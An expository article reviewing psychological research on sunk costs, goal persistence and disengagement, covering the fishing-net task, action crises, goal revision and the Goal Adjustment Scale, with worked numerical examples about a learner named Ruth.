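Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that was deciding whether to fund a plane radar couldn't detect. A rival had just started selling a better and cheaper one. If the company had already spent 10 million dollars and finished 90% of the work, 41 of 48 students would have paid to complete the plane. If it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would have put a million dollars into building one. Other students who read the same stories put the plane's chance of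 financial success at 41% if the company had already invested in it and 34% if it hadn't. It is unclear whether this optimism made people invest or helped them justify investing.

Arkes and Blumer also tested the idea with real money by giving random discounts to some of the first 60 people who bought season tickets to a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full 15 dollars used an average of 4.11 tickets, while those with a discount of 2 or 7 dollars used about 3.3. A strength of the design is that everyone had been willing to pay full price. But the discounts made no significant difference to attendance over the whole season, and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one.

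One of Arkes and Blumer's best-known questions may have little to do with sunk costs. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, then noticed that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, the students expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer later asked other students to imagine winning a free trip to either place, with the same prices and the same preference for Wisconsin, and 44 of 86 chose Michigan. The higher price alone may have made the Michigan trip seem better.

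A meta-analysis of about 100 comparisons found that people were more likely to stick with an option they had already spent money on, a medium-sized sunk cost effect (d = 0.50). The effect was similar for using something already paid for and for putting more money into an unfinished project. Familiarity with economics made no clear difference, but the effect was smaller among older people when they were deciding whether to use something they had paid for.

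Most of these comparisons used imaginary scenarios, and the effect doesn't always appear in real life. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no evidence that people who paid more used it more.

The economist Richard Thaler explained sunk costs using prospect theory, which holds that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in euros. Going out in the storm is as bad for Ruth as losing 16 euros, so it causes her 4 units of pain. The concert would give her 4 units of pleasure, so with a free ticket she doesn't mind whether she goes.

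Now suppose the ticket cost her 9 euros. If she stays at home, she has lost 9 euros for nothing, which hurts by 3. If she goes, she counts the ticket and the storm as one loss of 25, which hurts by 5, but the concert makes up for 4 of that. Going leaves her down 1 instead of 3, so she goes.

Arkes and Blumer think people also dislike feeling wasteful. They asked students which of two identical TV dinners they would eat if they had to throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the one that had cost $5 and 2 chose the one that had cost $3.

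### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes respond to failure by investing more, which researchers call escalation of commitment. Arkes and Blumer describe an experiment by Staw (1976), in which business students who felt responsible for an investment put more money into it if it had gone badly than if it had gone well. Sunk costs may be one reason, but people may also want to prove that their original decision was right.

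If people keep investing to justify their own decisions, they should do so less when somebody else made the decision. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students (64%) wanted to finish it, compared with 85% when students imagined being in charge. But only 2 of 37 wanted that company to build the plane if it hadn't yet invested anything. Personal responsibility therefore seems to strengthen the sunk cost effect but not fully explain it.

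Persisting after putting a lot of time or money into a goal can be reasonable, because the investment may have brought someone closer to it. If a bus comes every half hour, someone who has waited 25 minutes has more reason to keep waiting than someone who has just arrived, since the next one is due within five minutes. To show that people persist too long, researchers need to work out how much the progress already made is worth.

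### The fishing-net task

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) designed a game to do this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, and researchers have since given it to language models. Thirty people played it in a brain scanner, trying to fill as many fishing nets as they could in 300 turns, or trials. They earned 25 pence for each full net and nothing for a partly full one.

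On every trial, players saw how much crab, octopus and fish they could add to the net. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching to another meant losing everything already in it. These amounts drifted from trial to trial and occasionally jumped or collapsed. A player collecting crab might want to switch because crab was suddenly scarce or fish was suddenly plentiful.

Suppose a net holds 100 units and Ruth has already collected 60 units of crab. She can add 5 more per trial, so she needs eight trials to collect the remaining 40. If she switches to fish, she has to start again from zero, but she can add 20 units per trial and fill the net in five trials. Switching saves her three trials:

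value of switching = trials needed if she stays − trials needed if she switches = 8 − 5 = 3

This calculation assumes the offers stay the same. In the game they changed, so Holton and colleagues built a model that simulated many possible futures and chose the seafood that would fill the net fastest on average. The model fully counted what was already in the net, so sensible persistence wasn't classed as a mistake.

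They also tested simpler rules, such as always taking the largest offer. That rule would work for Ruth here, but it would fail if the fish offer were only 10, because she would then need ten trials to fill the net with fish and should stick with crab. The forward-looking model fitted people's choices better than any simpler rule, which suggests that players understood the game and planned ahead.

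Even so, they were less likely to switch than the model. Holton and colleagues measured this with the indifference point, the value of switching at which someone is equally likely to stay or switch. An optimal player has an indifference point of zero, because saving any time is a reason to switch. An indifference point above zero indicates a persistence bias, and one below zero means the person gives up too easily.

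The researchers estimated it by fitting a curve to each person's choices:

chance of switching = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × trials saved))

indifference point = −a / b

Here *a* is the person's general tendency to switch, and *b* is how strongly she responds to the number of trials she would save. Suppose Ruth has an *a* of −2.5 and a *b* of 0.5, which give her an indifference point of 5. If switching to fish would save three trials, the chance that she switches is 27%. If the crab offer fell from 5 to 4, she would need ten trials to finish, so switching would save five and she would be equally likely to stay or switch.

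The formula also distinguishes stubborn players from careless ones. A careless player, who responds almost at random, has a *b* close to zero, so she often misses good opportunities to switch but also switches when she shouldn't.

### Staying too long with crab

Every participant who was scanned had a persistence bias, and people who were more stubborn than others in one session tended to be so in the next. The bias also grew as players' nets filled up, even though the model already accounted for their progress.

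People didn't respond equally to every reason for switching. Suppose Ruth could fill her net in eight trials with either crab or fish. If the crab offer falls from 5 to 4, crab will take ten trials. If the fish offer instead rises from 12.5 to about 16.7, fish will take six. Switching saves two trials either way, so both changes give her equal reason to switch. Holton and colleagues call the first kind of pressure frustration and the second temptation. Both affected players less as they got closer to filling a net, but the effect of temptation weakened more.

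The researchers suspected that players paid more attention to their current goal and tested this in another 100 trials outside the scanner. Before each decision, pictures of the three creatures flashed for half a second, and players then had to click where each had been. Although their accuracy didn't affect the game, players were faster (d = 0.61) and more accurate (d = 0.42) at locating the creature they were collecting.

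People for whom this advantage in accuracy was larger tended to have a stronger persistence bias (r = 0.50). With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. A correlation also can't show that attention made people persist.

The result is only partly like goal shielding, in which people suppress rival goals. The longer players collected a creature, the better they remembered where it had been, but their memory for the other two creatures didn't get worse. This suggests they focused more on their current goal without necessarily suppressing the alternatives.

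It may also help explain why people can cling to goals in experiments yet quickly neglect their own resolutions. The game showed players their half-full net on every trial, whereas Ruth can go weeks without seeing her Portuguese textbook. If people stay committed partly by paying attention to a goal, they may become less committed once they stop thinking about it.

The comparison with an optimal player may be a little unfair, because the model used the exact rules for how offers changed, while the players had practised for only about 20 minutes. A player who wrongly expected a good fish offer to disappear quickly might have thought she was right to stick with crab.

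Holton and colleagues describe each kind of seafood as a goal, but players also collected crab to fill a net, and filled nets to earn money. They kept those higher goals throughout. The optimal model gave up crab more readily than people did because its choices depended only on how quickly it could fill the net. The task therefore shows that people hold on to subgoals for too long, but it doesn't test whether they would give up something they wanted for its own sake.

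### Patients who switched more readily

In the brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the brain behind the forehead, tracked players' progress even between decisions. This tracking was stronger in players with a larger persistence bias (r = 0.46) and in those who paid more attention to their current goal (r = 0.48). Another region, the anterior cingulate cortex, was more active when switching was more worthwhile and when players switched.

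Since scans alone can't show that a region causes persistence, Holton and colleagues also recruited 26 people with brain damage, 23 of whom they could include in the analysis. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was the only region where damage predicted a smaller persistence bias. Five patients had damage there, including four with damage at the exact spot the scans had identified. A 2023 preprint of the study, Holton, Grohn and colleagues' *VmPFC supports persistence during goal pursuit through selective attention*, gives the average indifference points:

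| Group | People | Trials a switch had to save for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage at that spot | 4 | 2.3 |
| Patients with damage elsewhere | 19 | 6.1 |
| Healthy people of similar age | 27 | 5.3 |

In the example where switching to fish saves three trials, someone with the first group's average indifference point would probably switch, while someone with either other group's average would probably stay. Five or six trials is a large saving to require, since people typically filled a whole net in about seven.

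The five patients with ventromedial damage also needed about 0.8 fewer trials to fill each net than the other patients did. They needed about 0.3 fewer than healthy people, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. They didn't respond more randomly than the other groups, so they seem to have switched more often when switching was worthwhile. This is much better evidence of a cause than the scans provide, though it comes from very few patients.

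The damage is unlikely to be an advantage in general. In her doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, Holton (2024) tested people with damage to the wider medial prefrontal cortex on a four-in-a-row board game. They could think ahead about as well as others but planned worse, apparently because they were more likely to overlook relevant information. Ignoring the alternatives hurts performance in the fishing game because a better one often appears, but other tasks have far more distractions and fewer good alternatives.

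### Commitment before any investment

Sunk costs could explain some of what happened in the fishing game. A fuller net is a larger investment, so people should find it harder to empty. It is less clear why temptation should lose more of its influence than frustration, since players lose the same catch whatever makes them switch. Sunk costs also don't explain why people remembered the location of their own creature better in a test that had no effect on their earnings.

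People can also become committed to a goal before they have put anything into it. In their 2025 review, Holton and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards tended to stick with the goal they had chosen.

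Salespeople use a similar effect in low-balling. They offer a customer a discount on a car, wait for her to agree and then withdraw it. She is then more willing to pay full price than if they had never offered the discount. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from sunk costs because she hasn't paid anything yet. But she may also feel that she has given the seller her word, so low-balling is weaker evidence that choosing a goal is enough to make people hold on to it.

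Deciding to pursue something may affect how people and animals treat sunk costs. According to *Sunk cost fallacy*, a reference page on behavioural economics, Sweis and colleagues (2018) found that mice, rats and humans were sensitive to sunk costs after deciding to pursue a reward.

### Three reasons for stable goals

In their 2025 review, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that commitment can look irrational in a single experiment but still be useful in everyday life.

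People hold on to goals partly because it saves mental effort. Once Ruth has chosen a Portuguese class, she can ignore advertisements for other classes and think about how to get the most from hers. Switching between tasks also takes effort, but this can't fully explain commitment, because people often change their plans considerably to reach the same goal. Giving up a goal can also affect other people. If Ruth's partner has arranged to be home on Tuesdays so that she can go to class, quitting wastes his effort as well as hers.

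Another reason is that commitment can protect people from temptation. People often prefer a larger reward when both options are far away but give in to a smaller one when it is close. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and a simple version of the formula is:

value now = value when it arrives / (1 + hours to wait)

Suppose drinks with friends at seven in the evening are worth 5 to Ruth when she has them, and the satisfaction of finishing her class at eight is worth 8. While she waits, she divides each value by one plus the number of hours left. At nine in the morning, the drinks are worth 5/11 = 0.45 to her and the class 8/12 = 0.67, so she plans to go to class. At seven in the evening, the drinks are worth 5 and the class only 8/2 = 4, so if she reconsiders then, she will go for drinks. She is more likely to go to class, as she wanted to in the morning, if she treats the decision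 as settled.

Goals can also provide motivation of their own. A child may spend half an hour building a tower and then happily knock it over. The review cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of people who may play a sport for exercise or company but mainly want to win during the game. Ruth's goal of getting on with her partner's family is too vague to help her decide what to do on a Wednesday evening, whereas finishing chapter seven gives her something definite to work towards.

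People may keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving its purpose. Ruth began learning Portuguese as a means to something else, but once she has used her app for 200 days in a row, she may keep going to protect her streak, even if her partner's family has moved to Norway. She would then want to keep the streak for its own sake. People can therefore acquire new final goals without intending to.

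All three reasons are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of people's persistence they justify. The fishing game measured only how many nets people filled, so it did not count any mental effort they saved. If commitment is a sensible adaptation, people should commit more strongly when there are many distractions or when comparing the options takes a lot of effort. According to the review, it is an open question whether people can adjust their commitment in this way.

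### How someone could be committed and still quit

Some psychologists divide goal pursuit into two stages. People first compare possible goals, and once they have chosen one, they think only about how to achieve it. These theories are called Rubicon models, after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. With these models, it is easy to explain why people are stubborn but hard to explain how they quit.

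The two stages may also involve different kinds of thinking. Ruth might choose a class because similar ones have gone well, without comparing every alternative, and then plan carefully how to get there each week. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to choose goals by habit but planned more flexibly how to reach them. This would save effort, because planning for one goal is much easier than planning for all of them.

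Holton and colleagues suggest that people decide when to quit by monitoring how well their current goal is going, without constantly comparing it with the alternatives. People might have a minimum standard, based on how things usually go, and reconsider only when the goal falls below it. Animals searching for food often seem to do something similar, leaving a patch when it becomes worse than the average they remember, without having to know what every other patch is like.

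Suppose Ruth looks at other offers in the fishing game only when her crab offer drops below 4. If it is 5, she keeps collecting crab and never considers the 20 units of fish she could get. If it drops to 3, she looks around, notices the fish and switches. With this rule, she would respond to frustration but not to temptation. The players weren't as strict, since good alternatives still influenced them somewhat, especially when their nets were nearly empty.

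Such a rule would work well when a goal obviously fails. But if Ruth's class is adequate, she may never find another that would be twice as good, because nothing has gone wrong enough to make her look.

### Bratman on reconsidering intentions

The philosophical idea that intentions resist reconsideration owes much to Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire. A student may badly want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. But once she intends to go to class on Tuesday, she starts working out how to get there and stops considering plans that would conflict with going.

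Bratman thought that people need intentions like this because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with other people and with their own future actions. On his view, we should judge whether someone's general habits of reconsidering are reasonable, not just whether reconsidering would have helped on one occasion, because a good habit can sometimes lead to a bad result.

Suppose it would take Ruth an hour each week to check whether a better class was available, and over 40 weeks she would find one that saved her ten hours of study. She is right not to check every week, even though she will miss the better class, because checking would take 40 hours to save ten. But if she fails two tests in a row, a better class is much more likely to be worth finding, and she should look.

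The same reasoning justifies only some kinds of persistence. If Ruth already knows that another class is better and that switching would be easy, staying in her class saves her no further thinking. Having chosen her present class also doesn't make it any better at teaching her Portuguese.

An agent that could compare every available class in a second would have much less reason to avoid reconsidering, especially if it never got tired or tempted. It might still keep to a plan because others were relying on it. But if people are stubborn mainly because rethinking everything is hard, we can't assume a more capable agent would be stubborn in the same way.

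## How people come to give up a goal

If Ruth reconsiders her Portuguese class whenever she fails two tests, she may well end up in a better class. Giving up Portuguese altogether takes longer. She has to stop both studying it and wanting to speak it, and she may manage one without the other.

### Trying harder before giving up

Eric Klinger, one of the first psychologists to describe how people give up a goal, divided the process into four phases in 1975. Suppose Ruth fails a Portuguese test in March. At first she studies harder, and speaking Portuguese may seem even more attractive now that something stands in her way (invigoration). If the extra work doesn't help, she gets angry, perhaps with the teacher or with herself (aggression). When she stops believing that she can succeed, the anger gives way to sadness and resignation (depression). Eventually she no longer feels committed to the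 goal and can commit to something new (recovery).

Anyone watching Ruth in March would think she was more devoted to Portuguese than ever, but she may already have taken the first step towards giving it up. She might also pass the next test and go no further through the cycle.

The phases sound familiar, but the psychologist Veronika Brandstätter and her colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet tested Klinger's model. Psychologists have better evidence about effort. Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self proposed in 1989 that people put in as much effort as a task demands, as long as success is possible and worth that much effort, and that they stop trying when either condition fails.

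Suppose passing the next test is worth at most ten hours of study a week to Ruth. If she needs four hours a week to pass, she studies for four, and if she needs nine, she studies for nine. If she needs twelve, she stops studying, because she would fail even if she studied for ten. On this theory, people try hardest just before they quit, so it is hard to tell from their effort that they are about to give up.

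Many experiments support the theory, though some don't. The experiments mostly compare easy tasks with hard ones, so they provide less evidence about how people react when a goal they are already pursuing unexpectedly gets harder. Ruth also rarely knows how many hours she needs. When she doesn't know, according to the theory, her effort depends on how important the goal is to her.

Carver and Scheier, whose feedback theory explains why people coast, argue that whether people give up depends on how likely they think they are to succeed. When Ruth runs into difficulty, she pauses to judge her chances. She goes back to work if she is confident enough, and otherwise begins to withdraw. The threshold needn't be the same for every goal. She might give up a crossword when she thinks she has a 30% chance of finishing it, but keep trying to save her relationship at much worse odds.

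In a series of studies that included laboratory tasks and personal goals, people who thought they had already invested a lot in a goal were less likely to give it up when success looked unlikely. If Ruth has studied for two years, she may fail more tests before she starts to give up than if she had just begun.

### Torn between continuing and stopping

Between doubting a goal and quitting it, people often go through an action crisis, a period of inner conflict about whether to continue. *Stuck in Limbo* (Holding, Hope and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two students who want to get into medical school. One loves biology and volunteers at a hospital. The other is mildly interested but mainly feels that someone with her grades ought to become a doctor. If both score poorly on the entrance exam, the second student is more likely to wonder whether to go on.

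Holding and colleagues followed 425 students, each with three personal goals, over a semester. Students had milder action crises when they pursued goals out of interest or conviction, and more severe ones when they felt pressured. The same student also tended to have milder crises over the goals she had chosen more freely, so the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between confident and anxious people.

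An action crisis can begin after setbacks, when a goal becomes tedious or too demanding, or when an attractive new opportunity competes with it. Brandstätter and colleagues think the crisis changes how people think. Someone who has settled on a goal mostly notices its advantages. During a crisis, she weighs its pros and cons again, as she did before choosing it, while still pursuing it. This would help explain how people can quit at all, which Rubicon models leave unclear.

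Brandstätter and colleagues followed 283 psychology students in Zurich over 14 weeks. At the beginning and end of the semester, the students rated how important and attainable four of their own goals were. They also showed how torn they were about the goals by rating their agreement with statements such as "I have thought of disengaging from my goal". Students who were more torn at the beginning rated their goals at the end as less important and less attainable than their earlier ratings would have predicted. Students who gave their goals low ratings at the beginning didn't become more torn.

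The effects were small. A student who was one standard deviation more torn than average ended up 0.20 standard deviations lower on goal importance, or about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The average importance of the goals fell only from 4.60 to 4.51. But the researchers averaged each student's four goals, so a student losing all interest in one goal and keeping the other three might have barely affected the results.

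In two later studies of 364 people working towards a university degree, those who were torn about whether to continue came to see the degree as less desirable and less attainable. Those who thought it less attainable also became more torn. Doubts could therefore grow over time, as when Ruth's failed test makes her wonder whether to continue, which makes her less hopeful and gives her more reason to doubt.

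Being torn may also make failure more likely. Brandstätter and colleagues asked 51 male marathon runners, two weeks before a race, whether they were having doubts about running marathons. The more torn they were, the slower they ran (r = 0.35). A runner one standard deviation more torn than average took about ten minutes longer to finish, though his doubts may not have caused the slower time.

A few good days can prolong the conflict. Ghassemi and colleagues repeatedly asked people about a goal during their daily lives. People in a severe action crisis had more doubts after setbacks, while people in general had fewer doubts after something went well. If Ruth has one good conversation in Portuguese every few weeks, that may keep her from quitting without convincing her that she should continue.

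An action crisis is a period of doubt about whether to keep pursuing a goal. According to Holding and colleagues, people with more severe crises tend to quit sooner, but some overcome the crisis by persevering or by changing how they pursue the goal.

### Changing the situation or changing the goal

Jochen Brandtstädter described two ways of responding when life falls short of what someone wants. In the assimilative mode, people change their situation to bring it closer to the goal. Ruth might hire a tutor or spend a month in Portugal. In the accommodative mode, they adjust the goal to suit their circumstances. Ruth might come to feel that she gets on well enough with her partner's parents in English, and that speaking Portuguese was never that important.

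Brandtstädter measured tenacity and flexibility on separate scales, so a person can score high on both. Someone might fight hard for a goal while she has a chance and let it go easily once she doesn't. From middle age on, people tend to become less tenacious and more flexible. Researchers have found this both by comparing people of different ages and by following the same people over time.

Brandtstädter and his colleague Klaus Rothermund also claimed, more controversially, that people can't stop wanting something by deciding to. In their view, if Ruth resolves to drop Portuguese, she must already have started to value it less. She can only make that change more likely, for example by putting her phrasebook away. But the psychologist Jutta Heckhausen and her colleagues hold that people can end a commitment on purpose. In *Developmental Regulation Across the Life Span*, Haase, Heckhausen and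 Wrosch (2013) try to integrate Brandtstädter's theory with two others about how people manage their own development, something researchers had rarely done.

Experiments show that people can begin to give up a goal without deciding to. Rühs and colleagues gave participants a social goal and then prevented them from pursuing it any further. The participants came to find the goal less desirable, although nobody had asked them to give it up. Something similar happened to the quiz players who had to set aside one of two prizes.

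These experiments suggest that people control their actions more directly than their wishes. Ruth can cancel her class this afternoon, but she can't make herself stop caring about it by Thursday. The participants had only just acquired their goals, though, and the results don't show that deciding to give up a goal is useless.

### When time runs out

Some goals have a deadline set by biology or society. Heckhausen and her colleagues expect people to try especially hard as the deadline approaches and to give up the goal once it has passed, sometimes abruptly. Heckhausen and Wrosch (2016) point out that people can often tell when an opportunity will disappear, and give the example of having children as menopause approaches.

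*Developmental regulation before and after a developmental deadline* (Heckhausen, Wrosch and Fleeson, 2001) tested whether the biological deadline for having children affects when women give up that goal, comparing women of different ages, with and without children. If people withdrew only because of accumulated frustration, childless women would let go at many different ages. If the deadline matters, women who still have time should differ clearly from women who don't. The study found that women's approach to the goal depended on where they were relative to the deadline. Those who had passed it without having a child were better off if they let go of the goal and protected themselves psychologically, for example by not blaming themselves.

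This is a more serious test than a game with prizes, because few goals matter more to people than having children. But the study compared different women at each age, and those in their forties may have grown up with different expectations about family than those in their late twenties. The deadline also applies only to giving birth. A woman who gives up on that may still want to raise a child and may adopt one, in which case she has given up only one way of reaching her goal.

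Most goals have no such deadline. There is no date after which it is too late for Ruth to learn Portuguese, so she could go on intending to learn it until she is ninety.

### Aiming lower

Ruth can also keep learning Portuguese but expect less of herself. Suppose she plans to learn 30 words a day and manages only 20. The feedback theory predicts that she will aim for more the next day to make up the shortfall. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts that she will aim for fewer, because failing has made her less confident.

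Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure*, reviewed 28 studies to find out which prediction holds. People generally lowered their goals after failing and raised them after succeeding, as Bandura's theory predicts. The further they fell short, the more they lowered the goal (r = 0.43), and the more they exceeded it, the more they raised it (r = 0.54). If scores follow a bell curve, someone who misses a goal by more than average has about a 64% chance of lowering it by more than average.

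People lowered their goals after failure by less than they raised them after success. This fits the evidence that people hold on to goals too long, but the smaller adjustment isn't necessarily a mistake, since one bad day may be a poor measure of what someone can do.

The feedback theory does better when daily targets add up to a fixed total. Suppose Ruth has ten days to summarise 70 pages, or seven a day, and gets through only four on the first day. That leaves 66 pages for nine days, so she must either aim for a little over seven a day or accept that she will finish late.

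In a 1982 study by Campion and Lord, many students who missed the grade they wanted on one test aimed higher on the next, apparently to protect the grade they were aiming for in the whole course. They usually lowered that course goal only after failing repeatedly.

After failing, people lowered a goal less when it was very important to them, and some even raised it. They also lowered their goals less for activities they valued for their own sake, such as exercising or saving money, than for solving anagrams. Athletes who missed their targets were more likely to lower them in the second half of the season, when they had less time to catch up.

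In one study, people who were angry about failing lowered their goals less, much as Klinger's cycle would suggest, but sadness made no difference. Surprisingly, commitment to the goal also made no difference in two other studies, though one had only 25 participants.

Theobald and colleagues left out studies of people quitting, so their review doesn't show how often people aim lower when they might otherwise have given up. Most of the goals they examined were small, such as a score on the next round of a task. The difference between aiming lower and giving up can also be unclear. If Ruth cuts her target from 30 words of Portuguese a day to 20, then 10, then 2, she may never decide to stop learning the language, but at some point it becomes hard to say that she is still trying.

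### Stopping without letting go

When people do quit, their actions and their feelings don't always change together. Ruth could be in any of four positions:

| | Still attached to the goal | No longer attached |
|---|---|---|
| **Still working on it** | She goes to class and wants to speak Portuguese | She goes to class only because she has paid for it |
| **No longer working on it** | She has left the class but keeps looking up next term's dates | She has left the class and doesn't miss it |

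An employee who no longer believes in her company but needs the salary is like Ruth when she attends class only because she has paid. The employee's colleagues might think she is committed. People who have shelved a goal are usually still attached to it, but so are some people who have decided to give one up for good.

In *Choosing to lose it*, Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022) asked 510 students to name a meaningful goal that they were giving up or wanted to start giving up, and questioned them again over the next nine months. The students named goals such as getting perfect grades, becoming a dentist and staying with an ex-girlfriend. A second study followed 446 American adults for three months who were giving up goals such as owning a home, having another child and finishing a marathon in under four hours.

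The students had been letting go of a goal for an average of eight months, and the adults for fourteen. A few people had been doing so for ten years or more. Many still felt torn about quitting, a state that Holding and colleagues call an inaction crisis. In December, the students' average agreement with statements such as "I feel torn about letting go of this goal" was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. By March it had fallen to 3.7. Over the same months, their average rating of how far they had let go rose only from 4.7 to 4.8.

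The researchers suspected that people find it easier to give up a goal when they feel the decision is their own. For example, two students might have exam results too weak for medical school. One decides that becoming a doctor isn't worth the sacrifice and no longer sees herself as a future doctor. The other stops applying because his parents and careers adviser tell him to be realistic, and because he is ashamed of having held on for so long. He may spend the next year wondering whether to apply again.

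The results support this idea, though not very strongly. Students who had more reasons of their own for quitting felt they had let go more fully by May (r = 0.21). Those who still felt torn in December had made less progress by May (r = −0.37), and this held to some extent after the researchers accounted for their earlier progress. Pressure from others or from shame was hardly related to progress by itself (r = −0.04). It mattered more once the researchers accounted for the students' own reasons, apparently because students who felt pressured were more torn.

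The student study is partly circular. To measure whether people had reasons of their own, the researchers asked whether they agreed with statements such as "This goal no longer reflects who I am". Anyone who strongly agrees has already lost some attachment to the goal, so we would expect her to report more progress in letting go later. The adults answered a better question about how far quitting was their own choice. Their answers correlated with later progress nearly as strongly as the students' did (r = 0.18), so the finding probably doesn't depend on the wording. But neither study can show that feeling free to choose makes people let go.

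Some people may also be better at letting go in general. Among the adults, those who said they usually found it easy to abandon unattainable goals made more progress in letting go, but this wasn't true of the students. Older students made less progress than younger ones, while age made no clear difference among the adults. Holding and colleagues suggest that the older students may have been more reluctant to let go because they had less time left for some goals, which would fit the idea that people try harder as a deadline approaches. The older students may also simply have pursued their goals for longer.

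### How readily people give up goals

The argument from the human case assumes that people drop goals readily, which can mean often or easily.

Two findings on how often people give up goals seem inconsistent but could both be accurate. In Moshontz and Hoyle's study of New Year's resolutions, people had explicitly given up fewer than 7% of their goals after a year. In each of Holding and colleagues' two studies, 98% of people could name a goal they were letting go of, though they were asked to think of one and could include goals they only wanted to start giving up. Someone with 15 goals who gives up 7% of them each year drops about one a year. If letting go of each goal takes about a year, she will usually be in the middle of giving one up when a researcher asks.

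People probably decide to give up goals fairly regularly, but only a small share of the goals they have at any time. The share is much larger if we also count goals they neglect, shelve or scale down, but those are weaker evidence for the argument because people haven't rejected them.

How easily people give up a goal depends a lot on what else they could do. Aspinwall and Richter gave people anagrams that had no solution. With nothing else to work on, most people kept trying until their time ran out. When they could switch to other tasks, optimists and people who felt in control of their lives gave up on the impossible anagrams much sooner than others. Optimists are often more persistent, but perhaps here they were confident that they would do better at something else.

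People lose nothing by leaving an anagram unsolved, though. When a goal matters to them, they can feel conflicted for months before and after they quit. So it is misleading to say that people readily give up important goals, even if they readily stop working on them.

People who say that a goal no longer fits their values or reflects who they are seem the most likely to have changed what they want for its own sake, because they have done more than lose a means or forget a plan. But Holding and colleagues asked people how important their old goals had been, not what those goals were for. A student who no longer wants to be a dentist may have changed her deepest values, or she may have found another way to earn a good living.

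## What follows when people give up a goal

If Ruth gives up Portuguese and no longer minds, she might sleep better, or she might have nothing to do on Tuesdays. Psychologists have a lot of data on how letting go relates to wellbeing, but most of it comes from asking people how they generally react when they have to give up a goal. People who say they let go easily tend to be slightly less distressed than others, but they don't seem to be happier, and they make slightly less progress on their goals.

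### The Goal Adjustment Scale

In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues published ten statements that psychologists now call the Goal Adjustment Scale. Each completes the sentence "If I have to stop pursuing an important goal in my life...". People rate how often each statement is true of them, from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always).

Six statements measure goal reengagement, such as "I seek other meaningful goals". The other four measure goal disengagement, two of them through effort and two through commitment. Ruth might answer those four, slightly shortened here, like this:

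| Statement | Ruth's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal" | 4 | 4 |
| "I find it difficult to stop trying to achieve the goal" | 2 | 4 |
| "I stay committed to the goal for a long time" | 5 | 1 |
| "It's easy for me to stop thinking about the goal" | 2 | 2 |

The second and third statements describe trouble letting go, so researchers subtract those answers from 6. Ruth's average is 11/4 = 2.75, which is fairly typical. She stops working on goals easily but stays attached to them for a long time, yet someone who finds both stopping and detaching moderately hard would get about the same score. Ruth's pattern is probably unusual, since Wrosch and colleagues found that answers about effort and commitment were closely related (r = 0.72).

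A bigger limitation is that the opening words assume the person already has to stop. Ruth could give the same answers whether she drops a goal every month or once a decade. A high score doesn't mean that someone gives up many goals, or that she gives them up before she has to. The answers also describe a general tendency rather than a response to any specific goal, as *Getting trapped in a dead end?*, a study of self-control and boredom, points out. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) noted that most research up to then had measured this general tendency.

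People may also misjudge how they react. Wrosch and colleagues asked 115 students to name goals they had stopped pursuing in the past five years and to say how easy it had been. Students who scored higher on disengagement tended to say it had been easier, but the correlation was only 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the upper half on the disengagement scale has about a 58% chance of also being in the upper half for how easy they said it was to give up actual goals. Even this correlation is between two self-reports, one about how students react in general and one about their past.

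In *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients*, Janse, Sprangers and colleagues (2015) looked more directly at what people did. They asked 186 Dutch people with colorectal cancer to list their goals one, seven and eighteen months after diagnosis. They then compared the lists to work out how many of six strategies each person had used, such as scaling a goal back or putting it on hold.

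People who said they let go of goals easily used slightly fewer of these strategies in the first six months (r = −0.17). A high score for letting go easily is therefore a poor guide to how much someone will rearrange her goals when she falls ill. These people may still have described themselves accurately, because none of the six strategies means giving up a goal for good. The more cancer interfered with people's goals, the worse their later quality of life, but this link was weaker among those who said they let go easily.

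### Early studies of mood and health

In their 2003 paper, Wrosch and colleagues compared 20 parents of children with cancer and 25 parents of healthy children. Among the parents of children with cancer, those who scored one standard deviation higher on disengagement had depression scores about 0.46 standard deviations lower. Among the parents of healthy children, the difference was only 0.07. Letting go would plausibly matter more to people whose plans had just fallen apart, but with so few parents, the contrast between the groups was only borderline significant.

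Wrosch, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *Giving Up on Unattainable Goals*, followed 81 students in Montreal for about two months, and 65 of them answered the second questionnaire. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on disengagement at the start had 0.40 standard deviations fewer health problems at the end, such as stomach trouble and migraines, but no fewer colds. They also slept for more of the time they spent in bed, a difference of nearly half an hour in an eight-hour night. Students who found it hard to let go also became more upset over the semester, which could explain their poorer sleep.

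The researchers measured health and sleep only at the end, so the students who let go of goals easily may already have been healthier when the study began. People who see themselves as easygoing might also report fewer symptoms.

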